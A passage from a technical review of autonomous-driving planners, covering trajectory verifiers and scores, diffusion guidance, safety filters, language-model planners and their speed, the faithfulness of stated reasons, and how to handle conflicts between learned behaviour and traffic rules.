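- **G (standing still):** falls below 1 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at its current speed.

For example, two trajectories might both pass the verifier and have multipliers of 1. Trajectory A scores 0.8 for progress, 1.0 for time to collision and 0.5 for comfort. Trajectory B scores 1.0 for progress, 0.6 for time to collision and 1.0 for comfort.

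A: (5 × 0.8 + 7 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 14 = 12 / 14 = 0.857

B: (5 × 1.0 + 7 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.0) / 14 = 11.2 / 14 = 0.80

A scores higher, although B is faster and smoother, because time to collision has the largest weight. B's 0.6 for time to collision means the car would collide after 1.8 seconds if it held its course. B can still pass the two-second verifier because the verifier checks the planned trajectory, along which the car may turn or brake before then.

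If one in ten of A's positions is off the road, D falls to 0.9 and A's score drops to 0.77, so B now has the highest score.

Le Large and colleagues call the first three multipliers a safety gate, but only a zero excludes a trajectory. If one in 20 of A's positions were off the road, A would score 0.81 and still beat B. The nuPlan benchmark would give that trajectory zero. A finer scale is useful when both proposals have small flaws, but it also means that better progress or comfort can make up for briefly leaving the road. The score also has no term for red lights, speed limits or solid lines, so it relies on the two planners to obey them.

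### What the verifier and the score each contribute

Le Large and colleagues ran several versions on 1,118 nuPlan scenes in which other traffic reacts to the car.

| Version | Driving score | At-fault collisions | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive with its own check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
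| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with the shared verifier | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with the shared verifier (Mosaic) | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

With both planners running, the verifier reduced at-fault collisions from 40 to 16. Compared with the planners' original checks, it reduced them from 25 to 16, which is probably closer to what an engineer would gain by adopting Mosaic. The shared verifier works at all speeds and comes with harder braking, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

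Selecting between the planners raised the driving score by 0.8 points over the better planner and cut the number of scenes scoring zero from 23 to 17. It prevented no further collisions, because each planner alone avoided them about as well once it had the shared verifier. The higher score doesn't depend on careful tuning, since it changed by at most 0.33 points when Le Large and colleagues halved or doubled the weights for progress and time to collision.

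A second planner also makes emergency stops rarer. The verifier rejected at least one proposal in 0.70% of time steps but both in only 0.12%, so when one proposal was rejected, the other was usually acceptable. Mosaic took modestly more computing time, at 2.0 seconds per scene compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive alone and 1.4 for PDM-Closed alone.

Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. They judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because five scenes start in or just before a crash and five contain phantom or unstable objects from the original recordings. They blamed two more on the benchmark, which assigned fault to the wrong car. The other four came from the constant-speed forecast and noise in the recorded positions. If this classification is right, nuPlan can show little further benefit from a better verifier, and harder scenes would be a more useful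 test.

### What switching costs

In four of the 14 types of scene, Mosaic did worse than the better of its two planners with the same verifier.

| Type of scene | Better planner alone | Mosaic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle (15 scenes) | FlowDrive, 95.10 | 92.74 | −2.36 |
| Changing lane (70 scenes) | PDM-Closed, 94.33 | 92.79 | −1.54 |
| Starting a right turn (98 scenes) | FlowDrive, 94.49 | 93.58 | −0.91 |
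| Driving at high speed (99 scenes) | FlowDrive, 96.60 | 96.27 | −0.33 |

Le Large and colleagues explain that one planner is consistently stronger in these scenes, so occasionally switching to the other lowers the average. The largest loss is also the least certain, since it comes from only 15 scenes.

The formula itself may contribute, because it rates each trajectory from scratch and adds nothing to the score for continuing a manoeuvre the car has begun. If FlowDrive's plan to pull out and PDM-Closed's plan to wait alternately scored higher, the car could edge out from behind the stopped lorry and back again. Engineers could add a bonus for consistency, but if it were too large, the car might continue to pass after an oncoming vehicle had appeared.

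Switching between planners can also help in scenes where each fails alone. In ten simulated scenes with crashed cars blocking the road, both planners scored zero on their own, while Mosaic scored about 30 out of 100. In the ten scenes that resemble the lorry example, Mosaic scored 26.9, FlowDrive 26.6 and PDM-Closed 9.2. Switching added very little there, and the ability to pass came almost entirely from FlowDrive, the learned planner.

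### Steering a model as it generates a trajectory

Verifiers and scores work on finished trajectories, but with a diffusion model, rules can influence a trajectory while the model generates it. To train such a model, engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories, and the model learns to recover the originals. On the road, the model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a trajectory remains.

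Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, steer this process with an energy function E, a number that rises as a trajectory comes closer to breaking a rule. At each step, the model estimates what the finished trajectory will look like. The program calculates E for this estimate and works out which way to shift each position to reduce it. It then adds that shift to the model's own correction. The aim is to change the probability of each trajectory x as follows:

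new probability of x ∝ original probability of x × e^(−E(x))

If the model assigns equal probability to two trajectories, and their energies are 0 and 2, the second becomes e⁻², or about 0.14, times as likely as the first, but not impossible. *DiRecT* (2026) makes the same point about this kind of soft guidance and proposes a sampling method that enforces the constraints on the finished trajectory instead.

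Like a penalty in the loss, guidance needs a rule that varies smoothly, so it suits rules about distance better than rules about priority. Zheng and colleagues recommend energies that act only near a violation, and they influence speed indirectly, through the distance covered. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) also guides positions, and applies the guidance late in denoising, when little noise remains. *BridgeGuard* (2026) notes that the result depends on the quality and strength of the guidance shifts.

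Temporal logic can supply a suitable energy, because its robustness value measures how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) used this value to guide a robot that moves cans. Violations fell from over 80% with other methods to 4%, and the robot still completed every task. Traffic is much harder, because the rules involve other people's movements as well as the car's own.

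A guided model can also satisfy one rule by breaking another. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, guidance against collisions alone made the car leave the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. The car stayed on the road once they added an energy for the road edge. Their examples of guidance are individual scenes, which don't show how often it helps. *G2DP* (2026) guides a diffusion planner with a grid over space and time. On the rare scenes from Hallgarten and colleagues, it scored about 11 points higher in collision avoidance and 10.5 higher in progress than Zheng and colleagues' planner. But this compares two whole planners, so guidance may account for only part of the gain.

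*GuidedWAM* (2026) compares guidance with correcting the finished trajectory, using the same road-edge rule for both. Correction gave a higher overall score, but it lowered the score for how smoothly one plan follows the next by 6.7 to 7.5 points, while guidance lowered it by at most 1.6. Correction bends the trajectory back only where the car's outline crosses the road edge, while guidance adjusts the whole trajectory. An engineer could use both by guiding the model first and then running a verifier to correct the cases that guidance misses.

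### Correcting the command with a safety filter

A safety filter changes the planner's command as little as possible to keep the car within a stated limit. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the limit. The filter finds the command closest to the planner's that satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The constant k sets how quickly the car may approach the limit. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the car is far from the limit and h is large, but does not allow it to fall at all when the car is at the limit.

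For following another car, h could be the gap minus 1.5 seconds' worth of travel, so h = gap − 1.5v. The gap changes at the speed of the car in front minus the speed of the car behind, which turns the condition into a limit on acceleration a:

a ≤ (v_front − v + k × h) / 1.5

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the one ahead at 15 m/s, the gap is 40 metres and k is 0.2 per second. Then h = 40 − 30 = 10, and a may be at most (−5 + 2) / 1.5 = −2 m/s². If the planner brakes at 1 m/s², the filter increases this to 2 m/s², but it leaves braking at 3 m/s² unchanged. With a gap of 55 metres, the limit would be zero, so the car would only have to avoid accelerating.

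If the car starts with h above zero and meets the condition at every moment, h never becomes negative. But the car may not always be able to meet it. If the car ahead hit something and stopped instantly when h was zero, the formula would require braking at 20 / 1.5, or about 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

Filters that work one command at a time may also ignore the planned motion over the next few seconds and make the car drive too cautiously, according to *PC-Diffuser* (2026). It therefore applies the barrier condition to the whole simulated trajectory and keeps the corrected version close to the original.

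*Winning a Won Game* (2026) measured the effect in 1,000 simulated races per filter with small model cars. A filter designed only to avoid danger kept 98.2% of races safe, but the car averaged only one overtake per race and often stayed stuck behind a slower opponent. A filter that also aimed to get ahead and stay there was about as safe, at 98.0%, and averaged 9.6 overtakes. In this setting, at least, the first filter's excessive caution did not make races noticeably safer. However, racing has no oncoming traffic or solid lines, so the result is weak evidence of how a filter would handle the lorry.

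Some filters accept a command only if the car could still carry out a prepared backup manoeuvre afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the choice of backup therefore affects which commands the filter accepts. If the only backup is to brake to a stop, the filter would block the car from pulling out around the lorry, because stopping halfway would leave the car in the oncoming lane. This would happen even if the road was clear for long enough to complete the pass. Adding a second backup, such as finishing the pass, would remove this problem.

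### Errors that the check inherits

A verifier, like a reward, depends on correct facts. If it takes them from the same perception and prediction software as the planner, both can make the same mistake.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one such system, CLRE, which takes a learned planner's trajectory, generates improved versions and rejects any in which the car would come within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position. This check helps even though the predictions come from the learned planner itself. On 36 simulated routes, there were 10 collisions with the check and 17 without it, over almost the same distance.

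CLRE checks a trajectory against only the most likely movement of each road user. If a pedestrian will probably wait but has a 30% chance of stepping out, the check ignores the chance of stepping out. Hu and colleagues tried a stricter version that required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%. The share of cases with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so they kept the simpler check. At the higher rate, a planner would often need its fallback.

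An independent sensor can catch some of the shared mistakes. CLRE adds a forward radar that limits the car's speed when something ahead is getting closer, whatever the planner predicts. The limit keeps the car slow enough to stop two metres short of the object, assuming a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking at 4 m/s². For an object 20 metres ahead, the limit is about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). Collisions rose from 10 to 16 when the radar limit and the new braking control were both removed. The radar covers only the path straight ahead, so it doesn't protect against a car approaching from the side.

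CLRE is also still too slow for a real car. Its planning adds about 100 milliseconds to the learned model's 132, and the simulated car needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The developers have already cut the collision check to under a millisecond, so most of the delay comes from generating the improved trajectories.

### When braking is the wrong answer

Most fallbacks end in braking, which is usually the safest simple choice. But the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. A monitor that intervenes too readily can also make the car freeze. The Mosaic experiment can't measure the risk of rear-end crashes well because it counts at-fault collisions, and the following driver would normally be at fault.

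Mosaic's emergency stop doesn't have to pass the verifier, because the car needs some action when everything else has failed. The stop follows a straight line, so on a bend with a radius of 150 metres, a car braking from 72 km/h at 8 m/s² ends up about two metres outside its lane position, far enough to cross the lane marking. On a wet road the car may not be able to brake that hard, and it would travel further.

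A wider choice of fallbacks helps. SafetyNet could hold its speed or keep its distance as well as stop. CLRE follows the centre line of its route at the speed it had when the last acceptable trajectory ran out, and slows down if radar readings make it necessary. These fallbacks also have limits. In a simulated failure of SafetyNet, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not restore a comfortable distance. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this partly to the checks, which had not limited how close the car could get to the line.

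## Can language models supply the driving knowledge?

A lorry with its tail-lift down will stay where it is for some minutes, but a planner can't work this out from a braking formula. A language model might well get it right, because its training text includes a lot about deliveries. Zhu and colleagues based their 2024 forecast on this kind of knowledge, and others had similar expectations. Li and colleagues called the shift from data to knowledge an "inevitable requirement" in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents knowledge-driven systems as the stage after rule-driven and data-driven ones, with language models among the main tools.

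### Knowledge that nobody wrote as a rule

Zhu and colleagues suggest how a language model might hold common sense. The model represents each concept as a long list of numbers, and the lists for "red traffic light" and "stop" may be close to each other in a way that matters for driving. The model learned that link and millions of others from text, without anyone programming them, so it may respond sensibly to a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

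The same property makes the knowledge hard to rely on. An engineer can't look up whether the model treats a solid line in Germany differently from one in California, and can't correct one answer without risking changes to others. Zhu and colleagues also warn that most language-model research is in English, so a model may contain more knowledge about some countries' roads than others. A written rule covers only what its author foresaw, but anyone can read it and it always produces the same result from the same facts.

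A language model's driving knowledge is therefore closer to an experienced driver's judgement than to a highway code. The model can put this knowledge into words, but the reasons it writes may have little connection to what the car does.

### A slow model that teaches a fast one

Large language models take a long time to answer, so several early systems paired one with a faster component. DriveVLM-Dual (2024) combined a vision-language model, DriveVLM, with a data-driven planning pipeline. According to Cui and colleagues, DriveVLM describes the scene from camera images, analyses it and plans in stages before outputting a trajectory. Ghosh and colleagues list its response time as 410 milliseconds on an Orin X, a chip for cars. At 50 km/h the car travels almost 6 metres in that time, so a faster component has to react if a child steps out.

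*Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes LeapAD, which instead uses the slow model mostly as a teacher. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters turns the camera images into short descriptions of the objects that matter, including each one's lane, distance and movement. During practice in the CARLA simulator, GPT-4, the slow model, uses these descriptions and some traffic rules to decide what the car should do. Its reasons and decisions go into a memory bank, and a much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, trains on them.

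The small model then drives. Along with each new scene, the program gives it the most similar scenes from the memory bank, usually three, as examples. Twice a second, the model chooses a simple command such as accelerate, slow down or stop, and a conventional controller carries it out. After an accident, GPT-4 reviews the moments before it, looks for the mistake and adds a corrected example to the memory bank.

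Ma and colleagues tested LeapAD on short routes, averaging 70 metres, in a simulated town. It scored 83.1 out of 100, compared with 81.3 when GPT-4 made every decision, so LeapAD's small model seems to have learned most of what it could from GPT-4 for this task. The small model is also about five times as fast. But the memory bank included practice in the test town. LeapAD scored 75.7 without that practice, and 66.4 with neither that practice nor the retrieved examples.

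LeapAD also beat the other camera-only systems in the comparison, the best of which scored 65.3. It needed only 11,000 labelled frames, while most of the others needed more than 100,000. This is better evidence of data savings than any of the experiments with traffic rules, although the count excludes the enormous amount of text GPT-4 was trained on. InterFuser, a purely data-driven system that uses laser sensors as well as cameras, scored 95.0 after training on 3 million labels.

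### Looking things up before deciding

A language model can consult written rules instead of relying on what it absorbed in training. LLaDA, also from 2024, gives it the local traffic handbook. The system finds the passages relevant to the current situation, and the model adapts the car's plan to them. A car that crosses a border then needs a different handbook but no retraining. People can still read and replace the rules, which removes part of the audit problem. The model can still pick the wrong passage or misread the right one. Language models have made both kinds of mistake when researchers used them to label traffic laws or translate the laws into logic.

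Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid-Driving*, give the model structured experience as well as rules. Their system drives on a simulated motorway and receives the position, lane, speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. It divides the surroundings into four areas: the left lane, the right lane, the road ahead and the road behind. Each area gets a danger level based on its shortest time to collision:

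- −1 if the area is empty
- 0 if the time is 4 seconds or more
- otherwise, 4 minus the number of whole seconds

The risk of the scene is a weighted average:

risk = 0.2 × left + 0.3 × behind + 0.3 × ahead + 0.2 × right

Suppose the car will reach the vehicle ahead in 1.5 seconds and a vehicle in the right lane in 3.2 seconds, and the other two areas are empty. The levels are 3 ahead, 1 on the right and −1 elsewhere, so the risk is −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.6.

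Before the test, a car that chose its actions at random drove for about 100,000 frames in each traffic setting. A knowledge graph recorded how often each action led from one type of scene to another. If moving left from a given type of scene led 30 times to a scene with risk 0 and 10 times to one with risk 2, the risk of moving left is the average, (30 × 0 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 0.5.

At each decision, hand-written rules first remove impossible or forbidden actions. The program then gives ChatGPT-3.5 a description of the scene, the remaining actions and their risks, and the model chooses one of those actions. Wang and colleagues ran 40 drives of 30 decisions in each setting and counted the drives without a collision. They compared their results with those of *DiLu* (2023), a system that gives a language model a memory of past driving but no rule filter or risk graph.

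| Version | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 7.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| With the risk graph | 17.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| With the rules | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| With both (Hybrid-Driving) | 80.0% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| DiLu | 70.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |

In the densest traffic, the rules and the graph each add 7.5 points alone, but together they add 37.5. Wang and colleagues explain that the rules prevent common collisions, while the graph helps the model choose in situations the rules don't cover. The lead over DiLu is less certain, since it is only three or four drives out of 40.

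Wang and colleagues did not test the rules and the graph without the language model, for example with a program that always takes the permitted action with the lowest risk. Such a program might do nearly as well as the full system. The experiment shows that a language model from the early ChatGPT period drives very badly without help and that written knowledge fixes much of this, but it does not show that the language model contributes anything the rest of the system lacks.

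### A language planner whose proposals a written score judges

Ghosh and colleagues report results for their rule-based planner, RAD, both alone and combined with their language-based planner, LAD. They call the combination RAD-LAD. RAD extends PDM-Closed with lane changes and the ability to find new routes.

LAD receives a finished description of the scene, with lanes, crossings and other road users, rather than camera images. A small network converts each item into a form that a language model can process like a word. The language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has only 0.6 billion parameters and picks a trajectory from a fixed set of typical ones. It can choose immediately or write a short reason first, and a safety system can interrupt the writing at any point and still get a trajectory. To give the reason, the model fills in two blanks in a fixed sentence, for instance that the car is crossing a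 pick-up zone and turning left.

In the combined system, LAD's trajectory and some variations of it join the candidates that a rule-based planner generates. A written scoring rule then selects one. The language model can therefore contribute a way around the lorry that the other candidates lack, but the car follows it only if the scoring rule selects it.

The table gives scores out of 100 on nuPlan with reactive traffic. The hard scenes come from Test14-Hard, a selection of cases that PDM-Closed handles badly. The rare scenes come from InterPlan, the benchmark with the blocked lanes.

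| Planner | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes | Rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD (rule-based) | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| LAD (language-based) | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |

Adding the language model to RAD raised the score by 0.8 points on the hard scenes and 2 on the rare ones. Improvements to the written geometry had already raised it by 5 and 30 points, respectively. Ghosh and colleagues see the two planners as complementary, with the language model contributing most where traffic is ambiguous. The direction of the results fits this view, but the gains are small. RAD also isn't purely rule-based, because its candidates include typical trajectories from recorded driving.

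LAD's development supports the same conclusion. The planner initially couldn't see static objects such as cones and barriers, and including them in the scene description raised its score on the hard scenes from 59.7 to 68.5. Training on questions and answers about driving, written by a larger language model, and on short descriptions of what the car was doing raised it less, from 68.9 to 70.8. On ordinary scenes, a better steering and speed controller added 4.1 points.

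### Invented facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements with no basis in their input. Zhu and colleagues note that driving has very little tolerance for this. They recommend better training and retrieval, as well as separate rules to check whether the output is reasonable. Hybrid-Driving supports the use of such rules. In its four-lane setting, the rule filter alone raised the share of drives without a collision from 7.5% to 50%.

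But the filter, like any verifier, needs correct facts. In Hybrid-Driving and RAD-LAD, a simulator supplies the positions of other vehicles without using camera images, so the language model cannot corrupt the information that the rules use. LeapAD lacks this protection because GPT-4 and the small driving model both depend on the vision-language model's description. If that description leaves out a cyclist, both will plan as though the cyclist weren't there. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language model doesn't learn from the analysis of accidents, so it may make the same mistake again.

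External rules are therefore a good reply to this objection only when the language model doesn't also supply their facts.

### Delay

Engineers can reduce the delay through distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce what a large one does. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distills SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives from a front camera and generates commentary on its driving. The smaller model learned to match SimLingo's trajectories, the words of its commentary, and some of its internal representations of the image and the driving task. It also trained on the correct trajectories and comments from the original dataset.

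On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, the student scored 34.05 without distillation and 85.17 with it. The teacher scored 85.07. The student took 34 milliseconds per frame. The teacher took 1,544 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 21 metres.

| Model | Text while driving | Time per decision | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM | Yes | 410 ms | Orin X car chip |
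| SimLingo | Yes | 1,544 ms | A100 data-centre GPU |
| RT-VLA | Yes | 196 ms | A100 |
| RT-VLA | No | 34 ms | A100 |
| LAD | 10 tokens at most | 102 ms | A6000 workstation GPU |
| LAD | No | 43 ms | A6000 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The hardware differs too much for an exact comparison, and LAD's times exclude the time spent interpreting camera images. Still, delay no longer rules out every model with a language component. A driving model built on a small language model can respond in well under a tenth of a second, at least on a powerful GPU.

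The jump from 34 to 85 is good evidence for distillation but weak evidence that language knowledge improves driving. Huang and colleagues also tested SimLingo-BASE, a version of the teacher with no language ability, which scored 85.94, slightly more than the teacher or the student, and took only 41 milliseconds. The student evidently benefited from copying a competent driver, as OPTED's student did, but these scores provide no evidence that the driver needed language ability.

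The teacher takes a second and a half per frame, so it should drive much worse than the student, which takes a thirtieth of a second, but the two scored the same. Perhaps the simulator mostly waits for the model's answer, in which case the benchmark understates the harm that delay would do on a real road. Huang and colleagues do show two scenes in which the student merges or changes lane sooner than the teacher, which they attribute to its faster inference.

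RT-VLA reaches 34 milliseconds by leaving the language part out of the driving. The car records what it sees, and if something goes wrong, engineers can feed the recording to the language part to get a commentary. In one example, according to the commentary, the car tried to follow the vehicle ahead and failed to stop in time. Such commentary may help engineers sort failures, but it cannot have influenced the car's actions because it was generated afterwards.

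### Stated reasons and real causes

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the action, and a fluent explanation can easily be unfaithful. RT-VLA's results hint at this, because two versions that differed widely in driving ability got similar scores for their commentary, which another language model rated against reference texts. The version that scored 34 for driving got 44.6 for commentary, and the distilled version that scored 85 for driving got 47.0.

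Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, trace the problem to the training examples. In most datasets, people or other models write the reasons afterwards, by inferring a plausible explanation from the trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for instance, learns from such labels, though its developers structured them around causes. A rule-based planner's reasons don't have to be guessed, because its program can record each step that led to its choice.

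Gao and colleagues ran three planners in simulation. One uses the Intelligent Driver Model, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third is PDM-Closed. They recorded each planner's internal calculations and converted them into text with four parts: the scene, the rule or safety limit in force, the options considered and the decision. For each type of scene, they used the planner that performed best in a closed-loop test. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to write out the reasoning and then the trajectory from camera images.

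One example is a red light 11.6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 4.3 m/s. The planner calculates that the car needs a gap of 12.9 metres, so it brakes gently, at 0.28 m/s². It repeats the calculation for each half-second until the car stops. The training text lists all these steps in order, either in a short version or in one about two to three times as long.

The researchers compared these models with one that learned the same trajectories without reasoning. They measured error as the average distance from the planner's trajectory over three seconds, and counted a trajectory as a miss if its error exceeded a set threshold.

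| Training text | Error, 3 cameras | Misses, 3 cameras | Error, 8 cameras | Misses, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Short reasoning | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed reasoning | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

These are large improvements in accuracy, and most of the benefit comes from the short version. But Gao and colleagues don't measure faithfulness. They argue that the reasoning is faithful "by construction", since the text and the trajectory come from the same run of the same planner. That is true of the training examples, but it may not be true of the trained model, which could learn to write a correct-looking record and still work out the trajectory from something else in the images.

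The lower error is indirect evidence that the model uses its own text. The record lists the planned braking for every half-second, so by writing it, the model has already done much of the arithmetic for the trajectory. A direct test would be to edit the text before the model continues, for example by deleting the mention of a red light, and check whether the car still stops. Another would be to count how often the stated decision and the trajectory disagree. Either test could be run on the existing model with fairly little effort.

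Even a perfectly faithful model of this kind would have its teachers' limits. For example, a model trained on PDM-Closed's records would also get stuck behind the lorry. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only in simulation and in the open loop.

Their method also adds to the delay, because the model has to finish writing before it can plan. LAD took 222 milliseconds to plan with 40 tokens of text, and even the short record for the red light is many times longer than 40 tokens. RT-VLA is fast because it gives its reasons after it has planned, so those reasons cannot influence the plan. Nobody has yet shown a driving model that writes a detailed reason, acts on it and still responds within a tenth of a second.

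### The 2024 verdict, two years on

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues rated how much language models could help with ten challenges in self-driving. They expected a comprehensive solution to five, including perception in real-world conditions, prediction and the quality of training data. They expected a partial solution to four, including planning under complex constraints and explaining decisions. They expected only some improvement in the remaining one, adapting vehicle control to different conditions.

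In the journal version, *A Survey on Large Language Model-Powered Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeat the forecast almost word for word. They go further by calling language models and related models the best choice for full self-driving until AI changes fundamentally again. But they are more doubtful about the evidence, warning that tests vary too much to support many claims of superior performance. They also question whether a car's hardware can run such large models. Until the models respond quickly and reliably, the researchers recommend using them only for tasks that can wait.

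That advice now seems too cautious for small models and about right for large ones. LAD and RT-VLA are fast enough to plan continuously on a powerful GPU. *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes delay as a critical bottleneck for large models on vehicle hardware.

Planning still deserves the middle rating. Some results favour language models. *Research on Decision-making of Autonomous Driving in Highway Environment* (Wang and Tan, 2025) reports a success rate 7% higher than rule-based methods and 4% higher than data-driven ones on simulated motorways. But RAD-LAD gained only a little from its language model, and SimLingo drove slightly better without language. The ability to explain decisions also deserves the middle rating, because models now produce explanations easily but none of these experiments tests whether the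 explanations are true.

The models in these experiments are also old or very small. Zhu and colleagues point out that newer models greatly surpass GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which driving researchers often use. A leading model of late 2026 would certainly know more about delivery lorries than Qwen3-0.6B does, but no such model drives in these experiments, and its size would make the delay worse.

However, a large model can write training material before the car leaves the factory. GPT-4 wrote LeapAD's examples, and a larger Qwen model wrote LAD's questions and answers. This is the most promising way to use language models' knowledge, because slowness matters little at that stage and people can inspect the text before a smaller model trains on it. The forecast is less convincing about what happens on the road. In Hybrid-Driving, written rules limit the actions the language model can choose from,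 and in RAD-LAD, a written score determines whether the car follows the language model's proposal.

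## What should the car do when learned behaviour and a rule disagree?

Suppose a learned planner proposes pulling out around the stopped lorry, and a verifier rejects the plan because the car would cross a solid line. The verifier's decision automatically overrides the planner's. That is sensible if the planner has made a mistake, but sometimes the rule is wrong.

### Where disagreements come from

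When the model and a rule disagree, the model may be driving badly, in which case the written rule should override it. Sisask and colleagues tested their self-play planner in 63 simulated scenes where one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, and the stop line changed the outcome in only one. In other scenes, the planner stopped for a pedestrian at a crosswalk just 14% of the time.

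A badly encoded rule can also cause the conflict. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule that sets a minimum distance from pedestrians who are off the road. In one scene, a car could keep that distance only by changing lanes. All 14 people who compared the two options preferred the car that stayed in its lane, and the researchers concluded that the required distance may be too large.

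Sometimes the law has an exception that the software lacks. Manas and colleagues describe specific exceptions, such as one for passing a stalled vehicle, and the doctrine of necessity, a legal defence for people who break a rule to prevent greater harm.

Two valid rules may also conflict. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark on combinations of traffic rules, includes a question about what a driver should do when an ambulance approaches. The correct answer is to pull over and stop, because Chinese law requires other road users to yield to emergency vehicles. This duty takes priority over keeping a steady speed and staying in lane to avoid disturbing traffic.

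Finally, the model may have copied a common human violation, such as driving slightly over the speed limit.

A recorded violation doesn't show which of these causes produced it. At the Chinese competition that Jian and colleagues monitored, the lane-marking violations ranged from crossing double yellow lines to driving astride a dashed line, and the record alone doesn't show why they happened. The researchers suggest that cars failed to yield because many systems seem to represent other road users as physical objects, without representing who has legal priority.

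### Telling the causes apart on the road

The car has to respond before anyone can investigate. The following table is a proposal, not a tested method.

| Cause | Evidence available to the car | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | An independent planner finds a lawful trajectory that works as well | Follow the rule |
| Badly encoded rule | The rule keeps rejecting ordinary driving in the same kind of place | Follow the rule if that is safe, and report the case to engineers |
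| Legal exception | Sensors confirm the facts that the exception requires | Apply the exception |
| Conflicting rules | A search finds no trajectory that keeps every rule | Use an order of priority |
| Copied habit | A lawful trajectory exists, and breaking the rule only saves time | Follow the rule |

The car often doesn't need to distinguish a model error from a copied habit, because it should respond to both in the same way. Exceptions to a rule are harder to handle because the car has to recognise when they apply. If the software mistakes a lorry waiting at a red light for one that has stopped to unload, it will make an exception when it shouldn't.

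Failing to find a lawful trajectory doesn't prove that the rules conflict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons for such a failure: another road user is breaking the rules, the written rules are too strict, or the software relies on a false assumption.

### Three ways to treat the solid line

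A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable trajectory must meet. A soft constraint adds a cost when a trajectory breaks it. Suppose the car behind the lorry has three options:

- **Stay:** wait ten minutes until the lorry leaves.
- **Wait for a gap:** wait 60 seconds for a clear road, then pass, spending eight seconds over the line.
- **Go now:** pass immediately, with eight seconds over the line and a 5% chance of a collision.

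If the solid line is a hard constraint, the car has to stay in its lane even if crossing the line is the only way to avoid a crash.

A weighted sum turns everything into one cost. With 1 point per second of delay, 5 points per second over the line and 1,000 points multiplied by the probability of a collision, the costs are:

stay = 600

wait for a gap = 60 + 5 × 8 = 100

go now = 5 × 8 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 90

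The car takes the dangerous option to save a minute. Raising the collision weight to 10,000 increases the penalty for going now to 540, so the car waits for a gap. But it would still accept a 0.3% collision risk, because the total penalty would be only 40 + 30 = 70. Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights vary greatly between scenes and are easy to misinterpret. Mosaic's score allows similar trade-offs.

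They also note that a weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises whatever the weights. Suppose three trajectories score (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two violations, where lower is better. One of the first two always has a weighted sum of at most 5 × (w₁ + w₂), so it beats the compromise, whose sum is 6 × (w₁ + w₂). But a strict order of priority would also reject the compromise, so this objection doesn't favour a hierarchy.

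A rule hierarchy compares the options on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If avoiding collisions comes first, the car can't pass now. If making progress comes next, the car waits for a gap and passes. If obeying the solid line ranks above progress, the car stays behind the lorry, as it would under the hard constraint. The hierarchy permits the least serious violation, as judged by an order that somebody has already chosen.

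Passing, even on a clear road, is probably slightly riskier than standing still, so if the planner compares exact probabilities, the car will never pass. Designers therefore have to specify how close two risks must be to count as equal.

### Rulebooks

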